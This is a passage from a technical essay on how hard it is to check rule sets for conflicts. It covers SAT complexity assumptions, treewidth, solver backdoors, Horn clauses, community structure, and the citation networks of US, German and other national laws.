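A lower bound that rests on a false assumption is unproved, but it may still be true. The Computational Complexity post makes this point about the consequences of ETH in general, and adds that the new algorithm gives nothing new for problems such as the travelling salesman. Translating those problems into 3-SAT creates too many variables. The same applies to computing treewidth, where the usual translation into SAT has a variable for each pair of points to record which one the solver removes first. For n points, that makes about n²/2 variables, so even a subexponential SAT algorithm is slower than the known methods, which take time 2^O(n).

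Without ETH, Grohe's theorem still holds under its own assumption that FPT ≠ W[1], although there is one less reason to believe that assumption. ETH implies FPT ≠ W[1], but FPT ≠ W[1] does not imply ETH, and a faster algorithm for 3-SAT does not give a fixed-parameter algorithm for Clique. The lower bound is less precise without ETH, because the exponent of N must still grow with the treewidth but could conceivably grow much more slowly than the treewidth does.

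For two-valued variables, a weaker conjecture can replace SETH for many purposes. Michael Lampis's *primal pathwidth SETH* is the conjecture that 3-SAT cannot be solved in time (2 − ε)^p times a polynomial, where p is the *pathwidth* of the primal graph, the smallest width of any decomposition whose bags form a path. Lampis showed that several lower bounds once based on SETH, including the 3^k bound above, are equivalent to this conjecture when the parameter is pathwidth.

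SETH implies the pathwidth conjecture, so the refutation of SETH removes an argument for the conjecture but does not refute it. The new algorithms' running times depend on the number of variables, whatever the pathwidth, so they don't help with a rule set of a million variables and pathwidth 20, which tables handle in about two trillion rows. Refuting the conjecture would take an algorithm that is faster than the tables on rule sets like that one.

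Marx argued in 2021 that conditional lower bounds are useful even to people who doubt the assumption, because they show that anyone who wants a faster algorithm must first disprove it. ETH and SETH have now been disproved, so it is reasonable to look again for algorithms that those bounds seemed to exclude.

### Checking every situation is still hard

The doubly exponential bound for conflict-freeness also relied on ETH, but a much weaker assumption is enough. A construction in the style of Lampis and Mitsou (2017) shows why. It starts with a list of 1,024 clauses about situation facts, each with three literals. The assistant has ten yes-or-no actions, which together encode a number from 1 to 1,024. For each clause j and each literal in it, there is a rule "if this literal is true, do not choose number j".

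The assistant can obey all 3,072 rules only by choosing the number of a false clause. A witness situation is therefore one in which every clause is true, and finding one means solving the original SAT problem. But the treewidth is only 10, because each rule involves just the ten actions and a single fact, which fit into a bag of eleven.

In general, a 3-SAT problem with n variables becomes a rule set whose treewidth k is at most a constant times log n. An algorithm that checked conflict-freeness in time 2^(2^o(k)) times a polynomial would therefore solve 3-SAT in time 2^(n^o(1)). The Computational Complexity post notes that an algorithm that fast would give subexponential algorithms for every problem in NP, and that OpenAI's result falls far short of this. So there is still good reason to think that checking all situations takes time doubly exponential in k in the worst case.

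### A limit on solvers that needs no assumption

One family of lower bounds does not depend on any conjecture, so it would hold even if P equalled NP. These bounds apply to clause-learning solvers, which learn only clauses that follow by resolution. When such a solver reports that no action obeys the rules, its run contains a resolution proof of the contradiction. If every resolution proof for a list of clauses is extremely long, the solver must take extremely long too, however well it guesses.

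The classic examples are *Tseitin formulas*, named after Grigori Tseitin, as is the transformation into clauses. In a hospital where doors connect the wards, for example, each ward might have a rule that sets whether its number of open doors must be odd or even. Adding up the open doors ward by ward counts each one twice, so the total is even. If an odd number of wards must have an odd number of open doors, the total would have to be odd, so nobody can obey all the rules.

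A person can quickly see the contradiction by counting, but resolution has no shortcut for counting. Alasdair Urquhart proved in 1987 that resolution needs exponentially many steps when the wards and doors form an *expander*, a graph with few lines per point in which every group of up to half the points has many lines leading out of it. An expander's treewidth grows in proportion to its number of points, so the tables also become too large to use.

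If the wards form a ring, the treewidth is 2 and a short proof exists. Alexis de Colnet and Stefan Mengel (2021) showed that, when no ward has more than a fixed number of doors, the shortest proofs in a restricted form of resolution, called *regular* resolution, grow exponentially with the treewidth. Low treewidth therefore separates the formulas of this kind that have short proofs from those that don't, at least in regular resolution.

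The limit comes from the method of proof, since adding up parity equations solves the hospital problem quickly on any graph. Some SAT solvers include this step, and the resolution bounds do not apply to them. A solver may also find a permissible action by luck when there is one, and the bounds do not rule this out. *Many Hard Examples for Resolution* (Chvátal and Szemerédi, 1988) showed that random lists of clauses are also exponentially hard for resolution once they have enough clauses per variable to be almost certainly contradictory. The variables in such lists are scattered at random, and people who write rulebooks have little reason to scatter theirs that way.

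### Checking a rule set today

Someone checking a rule set should treat a low treewidth as a guarantee that the check is feasible. If the treewidth is high enough to make the tables too large, the next step is to run an ordinary solver with a time limit. If the solver runs out of time, another option is to look for rules that count things or require odd or even totals, and pass those to a solver that can do arithmetic.

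Low treewidth alone does not make the check over all situations easy, since the ten-action example is hard even at width 10. In that example, all the situation facts bear on the same small group of actions, so a checker should measure how many facts bear on each connected group as well as the treewidth. If a dozen facts bear on a group, a solver can test every combination one at a time, since there are at most 4,096.

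## What other structure can make a densely connected rule set easy?

Some terms, such as "adult" or "emergency", appear almost everywhere in a rulebook. A variable like this is a *hub*, meaning that it is connected to very many others. Hubs make a graph look dense, but each one raises the treewidth by at most one. This is because we can take a tree decomposition of the graph without the hub and add the hub to every bag, which covers all the hub's lines and enlarges each bag by only one variable.

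### Two hubs in 200 rules

Suppose each of 200 rules applies only to adults in an emergency and links two other variables. Suppose also that these links form a tree of 201 variables. The two shared conditions are hubs, each connected to all 202 other variables. The whole graph still has a treewidth of only 3, because the tree has treewidth 1 and each hub adds 1. The table method therefore needs at most 200 bags of 16 rows each, or 3,200 rows in total.

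A checker can also fix the hubs' values first. The hubs have four possible settings, and each leaves a tree with at most 200 bags of four rows, so the limit is again 3,200 rows. The actual number is about 800, because no rules apply in three of the four settings.

Fixing the hubs helps much more when the checker has to cover every situation. Each table then holds up to 65,536 sets at width 3 but only 16 at width 1. "Adult" and "emergency" are both facts about the situation, so the rules are conflict-free exactly when they pass the check under all four settings of the two.

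A few shared definitions therefore do little harm, but each additional one can double the work. With twenty instead of two, the tables for a single situation could total 840 million rows, and with forty, about 9 × 10¹⁴.

The bound also limits how much removing hubs can help. If a rule set has treewidth 60, removing its five most connected definitions leaves a treewidth of at least 55, so most of the complexity remains.

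### Backdoors

Fixing a variable's value simplifies a rule set more than deleting the variable does, because the value also satisfies some of the rules. A *backdoor* is a small set of variables that leaves an easy problem once their values are fixed. It is *strong* if every setting of the variables leaves an easy problem, and *weak* if at least one setting leaves an easy problem that has a solution. Given a strong backdoor of b variables, a checker can solve the 2^b remaining problems one by one, which means about a thousand problems for ten variables and about a billion for thirty.

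*Strong Backdoors to Bounded Treewidth SAT* (Gaspers and Szeider, 2012) gives an example in which setting a single variable makes the rules easy to check. In a hospital version of it, 900 rooms form a 30-by-30 grid. Day rules link each room to its neighbours in the same row, and night rules link it to its neighbours in the same column. The treewidth is at least 30, so a full table would have over two billion rows. But only one kind of rule applies at any time, so setting the variable "it is day" to true or false leaves thirty separate chains of rooms. This makes the variable a strong backdoor, although deleting it would leave the grid intact. A rulebook with separate regimes for adults and children could have the same structure.

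Someone has to find the backdoor before using it. Checking every set of five variables out of 300 would mean going through about 20 billion sets, each with 32 settings to test. Gaspers and Szeider's algorithm avoids this search. For a fixed backdoor size k and target treewidth t, it either finds a strong backdoor of at most 2^k variables or shows that none of size k exists. It takes time cubic in the size of the rule set.

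If the treewidth is already small, the tables can solve the problem without a backdoor. If it is large, the graph contains many separate tangled regions, and a strong backdoor must break up each one under every setting. It can do this with a variable from inside the region, or with an outside variable that occurs plain in one of the region's clauses and negated in another, since either value then removes a clause. Gaspers and Szeider show that any backdoor of size k must include a variable from a limited set, which the algorithm can search. However, the backdoor it returns may be much larger than k. For k = 5, it may contain 32 variables, which have about 4.3 billion settings.

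*Strong Backdoor to Forests is FPT* (Bilyk, Munduzbaev and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact method for the simplest target, treewidth 1. It finds a smallest strong backdoor in time 2^(2^O(k)) times the size of the rule set. An earlier hardness proof seemed to rule this out, but it relied on clauses that contain both a variable and its negation, which are always true and which a checker can discard. For treewidth 2 or more, finding a strong backdoor of exactly the right size is W[1]-hard even with three literals per clause, so an approximate method is the best we can hope for. Bilyk and colleagues also prove that a much smaller factor than 2^(2^O(k)) would give an algorithm for 3-SAT faster than the ones that refuted ETH.

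Weak backdoors are harder to find, because the search must also find the right setting. For arbitrary clauses the problem is W[2]-hard, which is stronger evidence against a fixed-parameter algorithm than W[1]-hardness. *Solving SAT via Treewidth Backdoors in Linear Time* (Dreier, Ganian and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that takes linear time for fixed k and t if the rules contain no large *semi-ladder*. A semi-ladder of height d consists of d variables and d clauses, numbered so that each variable occurs in every clause with a higher number but not in the clause with its own number. The algorithm needs one limit on the height of semi-ladders for plain occurrences of variables and another for negated occurrences.

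Short clauses guarantee such a limit, because the last clause of a tall semi-ladder contains nearly all its variables. Long lists of fallback rules do not, because each rule carries all the earlier conditions as exceptions. Twenty cases of the form "if A, do this; otherwise, if B, do that; otherwise, if C ..." produce a semi-ladder of height twenty. Dreier and colleagues show that the problem becomes W[2]-hard again if the limit ignores which occurrences are negated, and W[1]-hard if the limit covers only *ladders*, a stricter pattern in which each variable occurs in its own clause and all later ones but in no earlier one.

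Strong backdoors are more useful than weak ones for checking rules. A weak backdoor leads to a permissible action if one exists. A witness situation has no weak backdoor, but failing to find a small one does not prove a conflict, because a situation without a conflict may have only large ones.

Even a strong backdoor with many variables can help if those variables fall into separate groups. *Backdoor Treewidth for SAT*, by Ganian, Ramanujan and Szeider (2017), develops this idea. Suppose a hundred departments each have three backdoor variables and share no rules. A checker can try eight settings per department, 800 in all, instead of 2³⁰⁰.

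### Horn rules

If every rule in a set is a *Horn clause*, a program can check the set for consistency in linear time at any treewidth. A Horn clause contains at most one variable without a negation. "If A and B, then C" and "never both A and B" are Horn clauses, but "if A, then B or C" is not. The program starts with every variable false and makes a variable true only when a rule requires it. If this breaks a prohibition, the rules have no solution.

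All five of the clinic's rules are Horn clauses, which also gives a shortcut for checking that every situation has a permissible action. If two situations each have one, then doing only what both actions include is permissible in the situation where the only true facts are those true in both. Any situation with several false facts is the overlap of situations with one false fact each, so it is enough to check the situation where every fact is true and those where exactly one is false.

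That means five situations instead of sixteen for the clinic, and 41 instead of about a trillion for forty facts. The clinic fails the first test, because when all four facts are true there is both an emergency and a legal hold.

One rule of a different form can make the shortcut fail. "If there is neither an emergency nor a legal hold, share the record" becomes e ∨ l ∨ s, which has three plain variables. It conflicts with "never share the record" only when e and l are both false, and the shortcut never tests that situation.

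A backdoor can handle a few such rules. Suppose twelve rules each offer a choice between two actions in a given situation, and all the others are Horn clauses. Fixing whether one action from each pair is taken leaves only Horn clauses, so the checker has at most 4,096 cases to try. Finding a smallest strong backdoor of this kind is fixed-parameter tractable.

This doesn't carry over to a check of all situations, because the right action may depend on the facts. A checker can safely fix situation variables first, but not action variables.

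*Backdoors for Quantified Boolean Formulas* (Eriksson, Lagerkvist and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem is PSPACE-hard when facts and actions can alternate without limit, even with a strong backdoor of constant size to Horn clauses. If the number of alternations is a parameter alongside backdoor size, the problem becomes fixed-parameter tractable for backdoors to clauses of at most two literals, but remains W[1]-hard for backdoors to Horn clauses of at most three literals.

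Another result from Eriksson and colleagues helps when many facts bear on only a few actions. Suppose forty facts bear on three yes-or-no actions, and each rule mentions at most two of the facts. There are about a trillion possible situations but only eight combinations of actions. The rules conflict in a situation if every one of the eight combinations breaks at least one rule. At most eight rules, mentioning at most sixteen facts in total, are therefore needed to explain any conflict. Eriksson and colleagues prove a general version in which an algorithm fixes all but a limited number of the facts in advance without changing the answer. Its running time depends heavily on how many other variables the facts are connected to and how many of the facts share a rule.

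### Dense but regular rules

A decision table can be a dense but repetitive rule set. Suppose it has forty rows, each a rule that gives a value for the same thirty facts and an action to take. Every fact occurs in every rule, so the incidence graph has treewidth at least 30. But if no two rows list the same values, a situation can match at most one row. A checker therefore needs to record only 41 outcomes (one of the forty rows, or none) instead of a billion settings of the facts.

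*Clique-width* measures this kind of regularity. A closely related version, *symmetric clique-width*, is defined by repeatedly splitting the incidence graph in two until every part is a single point. Points in a part belong to the same group if they have identical connections to the rest of the graph. The width is the largest number of groups in any part, using the splits that make this number smallest. For the thirty facts and forty rules on their own, no part needs more than two groups, one of facts and one of rules.

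*Model Counting for Formulas of Bounded Clique-Width* (Slivovsky and Szeider, 2014) gives an algorithm that counts the solutions of a list of clauses in polynomial time for any fixed clique-width. The exponent grows with the clique-width, and W[1]-hardness makes a fixed-parameter algorithm, which would avoid that growth, unlikely. The algorithm also finds its splits through *rank-width*, and the width of those splits can be exponentially larger than necessary. Clique-width is therefore most promising for rules as uniform as a decision table.

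### Communities

Rules can also form clusters, or *communities*, with many connections inside each one and few between them. *Modularity*, written Q, measures how clearly a graph divides in this way. It is the share of lines that fall inside communities, minus the share expected if the lines were placed at random but every point kept its number of lines. A community with a share a of all lines inside it and a share d of all line ends contributes a − d² to Q. Dividing the clinic's variables into {e, m, c, s} and {g, n, l} puts six of the seven lines, a share of 0.86, inside communities. The expected share is 0.54, so Q is about 0.32.

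Ansótegui, Bonet and colleagues (2016), in *Community Structure in Industrial SAT Instances*, measured the modularity of almost 300 formulas from the 2013 SAT Competition. Finding the division into communities with the highest modularity is NP-hard, so they used a heuristic that repeatedly moves variables between communities and then merges each community into a single point. Their values are therefore lower bounds on the true modularity.

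| Formulas | Average modularity |
|---|---|
| Hardware checks (IBM) | 0.971 |
| Scheduling | 0.894 |
| Planning | 0.865 |
| Cryptography (SHA) | 0.558 |
| Cryptography (VMPC) | 0.239 |
| Random 3-SAT, 4.25 clauses per variable | 0.170 |

Most industrial families had a modularity of around 0.8, although values above 0.7 are rare in other kinds of network. However, solvers also work across communities. After a solver had run into 100,000 contradictions on the planning formulas, the clauses it had learned lowered the formulas' modularity only slightly, to 0.834, but to 0.423 when measured against the original communities. Many of the learned clauses therefore connected variables from different communities.

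Newsham, Ganesh and colleagues, in *Impact of Community Structure on SAT Solver Performance*, found that modularity and the number of communities correlated more strongly with a solver's running time than the numbers of variables and clauses did. They also generated about 500,000 random formulas, and the hardest had a modularity between 0.05 and 0.13. However, Ansótegui and colleagues found that the modularity of random formulas mostly falls as the number of clauses per variable rises, so that range may simply correspond to the ratio of clauses to variables at which random formulas are hardest.

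High modularity doesn't guarantee an easy problem. *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (Mull, Fremont and Seshia, 2016) proves this by taking any hard formula and adding clauses that don't change whether it can be satisfied, until every two variables appear together in a clause. The proof then makes many copies with no variables in common. With a hundred copies the modularity is at least 0.99, but solving the result is as hard as solving the original. Similarly, a hundred departments with separate rulebooks would have high modularity even if each rulebook were hard to check.

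Mull and colleagues also studied random formulas in which most clauses fall inside one community and the rest link several. If 90% of clauses are internal and there are twenty communities, the expected modularity is at least 0.85. They proved that contradictory formulas of this type almost always need exponentially long resolution proofs, so clause-learning solvers take exponential time on them. The proof requires the number of communities to grow more slowly than n^(1/10), which is about four for a million variables, but their experiments suggest that the result holds with many more communities. They accept that communities could still speed up solving, but not from exponential to polynomial time.

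A natural response is to examine the structure within each community. In *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas*, Li, Chung and colleagues (2021) divide each community into smaller ones until no further division raises the modularity. If the smallest communities have only a few variables, none of them can contain a large hard formula.

Li and colleagues computed 49 measures of this structure and used them along with some older measures to model solving times for 1,880 formulas. The model accounted for 83% of the variation in the logarithm of solving time across all the formulas, but only 48% for formulas from cryptography. They also generated artificial formulas, varying one feature at a time. Enlarging the smallest communities from 15 to 20 variables raised the solving time from about 5 seconds to more than 5,000.

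Even so, Li and colleagues could not prove that a good hierarchy makes a formula easy. A good hierarchy excludes large expanders if there are few enough lines between communities at every level, but the formula can still contain smaller ones. They also construct formulas with good hierarchies that need resolution proofs of more than polynomial length. Finding communities in a network of legal provisions would therefore not show that the provisions are easy to check.

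### Which measures predict solving time?

Low treewidth and small strong backdoors guarantee that some algorithm is fast, but ordinary solvers don't use it. *Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance* (Zulkoski, Martins and colleagues, 2017) tested how well several measures account for an ordinary solver's running time. The table gives the share of variation in the logarithm of running time that each set of measures explained, adjusted for the number of measures. "Application" problems are industrial ones from SAT competitions, and "Agile" problems all come from one program for testing software.

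| Measures, with the numbers of variables and clauses | Application | Agile |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of clauses to variables | 0.03 | 0.84 |
| Weak backdoor size | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| Treewidth (upper bound) | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| Communities and modularity | 0.06 | 0.86 |
| Variables a learning solver has to branch on | 0.14 | 0.87 |
| Variables with the same value in every solution | 0.18 | 0.39 |

No measure explained much about the varied application problems, and the best combination reached only 0.29. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because some measures took too long to compute for most formulas. Zulkoski and colleagues considered it infeasible to find any useful upper bound on the size of strong backdoors. The weak backdoors they found in application problems contained about 3% of the variables on average. In a formula with 10,000 variables, that would be 300, which is far too many to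 try every setting.

Zulkoski also varied *mergeability*, the proportion of clauses that can be combined by resolution and also share another literal. The shared literal makes the combined clause shorter. Formulas with higher mergeability, especially contradictory ones, tended to take less time to solve, but this too is a correlation, not a guarantee.

The measure with the best support on both counts is the proofdoor, which Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026) define for contradictory formulas in *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers*. A proofdoor divides the clauses into ordered chunks, with a summary after each that uses only variables shared with later chunks. In the clinic example with a legal hold, the first summaries could be "do not notify" and then "do not log". A proofdoor is small if the summaries have few clauses, each clause depends on few clauses of the previous summary, and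 every chunk has low pathwidth. Singh and colleagues prove that a small proofdoor guarantees a short resolution proof, which an idealised solver can find in polynomial time. The whole formula can still have high pathwidth, as it does when the task is to prove that floating-point addition gives the same result in either order.

*Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors* reports experiments on hardware-verification problems in which solving time grew linearly in 333 families of problems and exponentially in 148. Both groups had low treewidth and high modularity. Small proofdoors were common in the linear group. In the exponential group, most of the proofdoors that the researchers could compute grew exponentially. Shuffling the clauses and literals in problems from the linear group made solving take more than eight times as long on average, even though shuffling does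 not change treewidth or modularity.

None of these problems came from a rulebook. Computing a small proofdoor is also NP-hard, and attempts to do so often ran out of time on the slow families.

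## How interconnected are real statutes and regulations?

Statutes and regulations are among the largest written rule sets in use, and their provisions cite each other explicitly. Several research groups have used these citations to represent national law as a *cross-reference network*, a graph with a point for each provision and a line wherever one provision cites another. A program can build such a network by searching for phrases like "section 552 of title 5", without interpreting the rules. The drawback is that the network records citations rather than the shared variables that primal and incidence graphs record.

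### Hierarchy and citations

Legal texts have a hierarchy in which titles contain chapters, chapters contain sections and sections contain paragraphs. Citations also link sections across this hierarchy. In *Complex societies and the growth of the law* (2020), Katz, Coupette and colleagues modelled both the hierarchy and the citations for the federal statutes of the United States and Germany in every year from 1994 to 2018. Their *hierarchy graph* has a point for each structural element and a line from each element to those directly inside it. Their *reference graph* adds a line for each citation from one section to another.

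The hierarchy graph is a tree whatever the law's content, so its treewidth of 1 is no evidence about the rules. Hierarchy lines can also outnumber citation lines in the reference graph, which includes both. The American statutes of 2018 had 828,100 structural elements and 88,600 references, so about 90% of the graph's lines came from the hierarchy. In Germany, with 161,400 elements and 139,100 references, the share was about 54%. Katz and colleagues suggest that subdivisions and citations are substitutes. As the law grew, American drafters mostly added subdivisions and German drafters mostly added citations. Counting both kinds of line together would make American law look more tree-like simply because of how its drafters lay out the text.

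Combining citations and the hierarchy in one graph can also make sparse law look dense. Suppose a country has 50 codes, and every two codes are linked by a single citation between two articles that have no other citations. The citations form 1,225 separate pairs, so their graph has treewidth 1, as does the hierarchy. Merging each code into one point along the links of the hierarchy gives a clique of 50 points, which has treewidth 49. These merges are contractions, which never raise treewidth, so the combined reference graph must have a treewidth of at least 49.

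Studies of French law show how much the choice of unit matters. *A Network Approach to the French System of Legal codes* (2012) describes the network between whole codes as dense. That study sampled 52 codes, according to *Network Analysis in the Legal Domain* (2015). *Network Analysis of the French Environmental Code* (2012) looks inside a single code and finds a "small-world" structure, in which a point's neighbours tend to be linked to each other and any two points are only a few steps apart. The smaller unit is more useful for checking rules, because clashes occur between particular provisions, not whole codes.

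### How much provisions cite each other

*Measuring Law Over Time* (Coupette, Beckedorf and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to regulations, the more detailed rules that government agencies issue under statutes. The table gives the paper's counts for 1998 and 2019, and includes only references within the same collection, such as from one American regulation to another. The last column is calculated from the other two.

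| Collection | Words (millions) | References (thousands) | References per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| US statutes | 15.2 → 21.4 | 80.1 → 112.1 | 5.3 → 5.2 |
| US regulations | 43.9 → 84.3 | 134.6 → 348.4 | 3.1 → 4.1 |
| German statutes | 5.0 → 7.7 | 86.4 → 144.6 | 17.3 → 18.8 |
| German regulations | 3.9 → 5.4 | 33.5 → 47.1 | 8.6 → 8.7 |

American and German statutes and regulations all grew a lot, but only American regulations became much more densely linked for their length. German statutes contain more than three times as many references per word as American statutes. The number of references from regulations to statutes grew by about 80% in both countries.

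The totals depend heavily on what a program counts as a reference. Lyte, Slater and Michel (2015), in *Network Measures of the United States Code*, found 92,166 references in the Code as it stood in December 2014. *A Multinetwork and Machine Learning Examination of Structure and Content* found 38,399 in a version from about two years later, but it counts repeated citations between the same two sections as one link and leaves out citations of whole chapters or titles. Coupette and colleagues also leave out references to whole chapters, and to Acts by their popular names. They note that such references are common, especially in American regulations, so their figures are underestimates.

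Despite these differences, a large share of sections in the studies have no links. Lyte and colleagues found links for only 33,239 of 67,286 sections. In the combined network of American statutes and regulations, about 45% of sections were isolated in 2019, compared with under 30% in Germany. But both networks became more connected between 1998 and 2019, with the largest connected part growing from about 40% to nearly 50% of all sections in the United States, and from about 55% to 65% in Germany.

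The links are also very unevenly spread. In most titles of the US Code, the typical section has about one link, while a few sections have hundreds. The most cited sections in Lyte and colleagues' network are mainly lists of definitions. The definitions for immigration law have the most incoming citations, with 447. A section on state plans for medical assistance cites the most other sections, with 251.

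Removing a hub lowers a network's treewidth by at most one, however many links the hub has. Whether its neighbours are linked to each other makes more difference. Coupette and colleagues searched for hubs whose neighbours are mostly not linked to each other, and called these patterns *stars*. In one American star, 1,700 sections cite the same record-keeping regulation, but the hub's 1,701 neighbours have only 26 links among them. Without the hub, at least 1,649 of those neighbours would have no links left within the star.

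The hubs in the two countries differ in how much they cite other sections. Among the hundred largest American stars in 2019, 86 had a hub that is cited by many sections but cites few, up from 76 in 1998. In Germany, the number with hubs that both make and receive many citations rose from 30 to 53. Such hubs create longer chains of references and can tie different areas together, so German law may be harder to break up by removing a few hubs.

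Most citations run from specific provisions to general ones. In both countries, the group of sections that can all be reached from one another by following citations made up no more than 15% of the largest connected part of the graph. This one-way pattern helps readers navigate the law, but it doesn't guarantee that the graph is close to a tree, because treewidth doesn't depend on the direction of the citations.

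### Clusters of related law

Citations group the law roughly by subject. Katz and colleagues merged the sections of each American chapter, and of each German statute or book, into one point. They then clustered the points with Infomap, an algorithm that simulates a reader following references at random and groups together the places where that reader tends to stay. They ran Infomap 1,000 times for each country and year, and kept two points in the same cluster only if they were linked by a chain of pairs that had shared a cluster in at least 95% of the runs. The clusters match recognisable topics. Welfare law was the main source of the law's growth in both countries, supported by tax law.

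Lyte and colleagues instead looked for communities of sections with high modularity. The three largest contain 1,807, 1,789 and 1,678 sections, and deal mainly with foreign relations, conservation, and banking and commerce. Each is small compared with the whole Code, but not nearly small enough for size alone to make consistency checking easy. Many communities consist almost entirely of sections from one title, although some combine related titles.

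*Layered community-aware layout method for complex statute network visualization* (2025) presents a method that divides South Korea's complete statute network into communities, divides those again, and arranges them to minimize overlap and keep line crossings low. The method outperformed other layout methods on a set of numerical measures and in a user study. However, a readable drawing doesn't establish that the network has low treewidth. For example, a square grid can be drawn with no crossings, but its treewidth grows with its side length.

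### What treewidth would such a network have?

No one appears to have published a measurement of the treewidth of any body of law. The counts of points and lines give only a very weak lower bound. A graph of treewidth k has fewer than k lines per point, and Lyte and colleagues' network has 2.8 references per linked section, so its treewidth is at least 3 if none of these references are repeats.

The nearest comparison is with the 25 real-world graphs on which Maniu and colleagues tested their heuristics. The graphs come from eight domains, including transport, social networks, websites and genealogy, and each had at least two weeks of computing time. The table gives the lower and upper bounds on treewidth for eight of the graphs.

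| Graph | Points | Lines | Lines per point | Treewidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid of the western US | 4,941 | 6,594 | 1.3 | 10 to 18 |
| Genealogy of European royal families | 3,007 | 4,862 | 1.6 | 11 to 24 |
| Public transport around Paris | 17,720 | 31,799 | 1.8 | 28 to 86 |
| Protein interactions in yeast | 2,284 | 6,646 | 2.9 | 54 to 255 |
| Mathematicians and their advisers | 101,898 | 105,131 | 1.0 | 56 to 515 |
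| Users of a computer science question site | 25,232 | 69,026 | 2.7 | 143 to 717 |
| Citations in high-energy physics | 34,546 | 420,877 | 12.2 | 469 to 9,498 |
| Links between Wikipedia articles | 252,335 | 2,427,434 | 9.6 | 1,007 to 19,876 |

The table method is feasible for the power grid. At width 18, each table has at most 524,288 rows, and the whole calculation involves about 2.6 billion rows. The royal genealogy is probably manageable too, with at most about 34 million rows per table at width 24. But at width 143, one full table would have about 2 × 10⁴³ rows.

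The physics network also consists of citations, but it has over four times as many lines per point as the US Code, so the question site is a closer comparison. The site has somewhat fewer points than the US Code has linked sections, and its density is almost the same. Its points are users, and a line joins two users if one has replied to, voted on or commented on the other's posts. If the US Code were as tangled as this network, its treewidth would be in the hundreds.

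Maniu and colleagues also fitted curves for how the upper bound on treewidth grows with the number of points. For a network of 33,239 points, the curve for road networks gives about 90 and the one for social networks about 680. These are rough extrapolations from a handful of graphs, and the true treewidth can be well below the upper bound. Legal citations also stay within their own topic more than contacts on a website might. But even at width 90, a full table would have about 2 × 10²⁷ rows, so the table method is unlikely to handle the citation network of the whole US Code.

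A network can have high treewidth even if it looks like a tree. The graph of mathematicians and their advisers has barely more lines than points, and no group of more than three people in it are all linked to each other, yet its treewidth is at least 56. Maniu and colleagues attribute this to how scientific communities intertwine. Marriages between cousins have a similar effect in the royal genealogy because they rejoin separate branches of the family. A regulation that cites two statutes from different fields likewise joins separate parts of a legal network.

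Maniu and colleagues also measured treewidth in artificial networks of 10,000 points. In these *preferential-attachment* networks, points arrive one at a time and each links to m existing points, favouring those that already have many links. They varied m from 1 to 20 and counted a treewidth below 100, the square root of the number of points, as low. Treewidth stayed low, usually at 1 or 2, only for trivial values of m. Above those values it jumped straight to a high level.

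This matters for law because Coupette and colleagues found a pattern consistent with preferential attachment. Between 1998 and 2019, the gap in citations between the most cited sections and the rest widened. With 2.8 references per linked section, the US Code is probably past the values of m that keep treewidth low. Treewidth jumped in the same way in the experiment's small-world networks, which is relevant to the French Environmental Code. But neither model includes the division of law into topics, so real statutes may have lower treewidth than artificial networks with the same number of lines.

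Maniu and colleagues attribute the high treewidth of real networks partly to hubs. But each hub adds at most one to the treewidth, so it becomes high only if many points remain heavily interconnected after the largest hubs are removed. Nobody seems to have tested this for law by removing the most cited sections and estimating the treewidth of what is left.

### A dense core with a tree-like fringe

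Many real networks have a densely connected core surrounded by a fringe that is close to a tree. A checker can use this structure even if the treewidth of the whole network is far too high. The usual heuristics remove points with few neighbours first, so the checker can stop once every remaining point has more than w neighbours. The removed points form a fringe of width at most w, and the rest is the core.

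For a graph of rules and variables, each piece of the fringe touches the core in at most w variables, so the table method can summarise the piece by listing the settings of those variables that the piece allows. With w = 10, the list has at most 1,024 entries. An ordinary solver can then work on the core with these lists as extra constraints. This works for one situation at a time. To cover all situations at once, each summary would have to be a family of sets, so w would have to be much smaller.

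In almost all the graphs that Maniu and colleagues examined closely for this, the core was smallest when w was between 5 and 10. At its smallest, the core had as little as 10% of the original number of lines for road networks, and around half for most other graphs. The physics citation graph hardly shrank. Raising w past its best value makes the core larger again, because removing a point means joining all its remaining neighbours to each other. In some of the social networks and other dense graphs, the core ended up with hundreds of times as many lines as the original graph.

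Legal citation networks probably have a large fringe. Isolated sections drop out immediately, and sections with a single link drop out at w = 1. Together these make up well over half of the US Code in Lyte and colleagues' data. It is unknown how large the remaining core would be, or whether it would consist of a few general provisions or of whole fields such as tax and social security.

### Why citations can't stand in for constraints

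Even if we knew the exact treewidth of a citation network, we wouldn't know how hard the rules are to check. The clinic's five rules never cite each other, so their citation network is five unconnected points, with treewidth 0. But their primal graph has treewidth 2, and four of the rules conflict when an emergency occurs during a legal hold. If the clinic's lawyer added a "see also" note to each rule listing the other four, the citation network would become a clique of five points, with treewidth 4, but the duties, and therefore the primal graph, would stay the same.

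Citation treewidth can be larger or smaller than primal treewidth by any amount. For example, a hundred rules that all cite each other have a citation treewidth of 99, but their primal treewidth is 1 if each rule only links one fact to one action and no two rules share a fact or an action.

For the opposite case, suppose a safety code covers ten chemicals and has 45 sections, each forbidding the storage of one particular pair together. No section cites another, so the citation treewidth is 0. But every two chemicals share a rule, so the ten variables form a clique with treewidth 9. With n chemicals the treewidth would be n − 1, and there would still be no citations. (These rules are easy to satisfy by storing nothing, but adding requirements to store certain chemicals would change that.)

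Many citations in real law don't constrain anyone. One American customs regulation cites 149 other provisions only to list the control numbers of official documents. A section of the German road traffic regulations cites 75 provisions to make violating them a punishable offence. That matters to a court but gives drivers no new duty, because they already had to follow those provisions. Lyte and colleagues note that a citation can also supply a definition, establish authority, create an exception or repeal a law. A constraint graph should include exceptions but can often leave out grants of authority.

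Constraints between provisions that don't cite each other are harder to count, because a program has to recognise that the provisions are about the same thing. Coupette and colleagues deliberately leave out links that arise when a provision uses a term defined elsewhere. *A Multinetwork and Machine Learning Examination of Structure and Content* tests how well the subject matter of a section of the US Code predicts its citations. It describes each section as a mixture of 100 topics, based on its words, and uses those topics to predict which sections it cites. On average, slightly fewer than two of the first ten predictions were right. Similar content and citations therefore overlap, but neither is a good substitute for the other.

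The most direct evidence comes from Korean criminal law. *GReX* (An, Rhim and Kim, 2025) built a network of 192,974 legal articles with 339,666 links and trained a program to find articles that conflict. It defines two rules as conflicting if they lead to different outcomes and the conditions of one include all the conditions of the other. For example, the Criminal Act punishes taking opium with up to five years in prison, while the Narcotics Control Act punishes using narcotic drugs, which include opium, with up to ten years or a fine.

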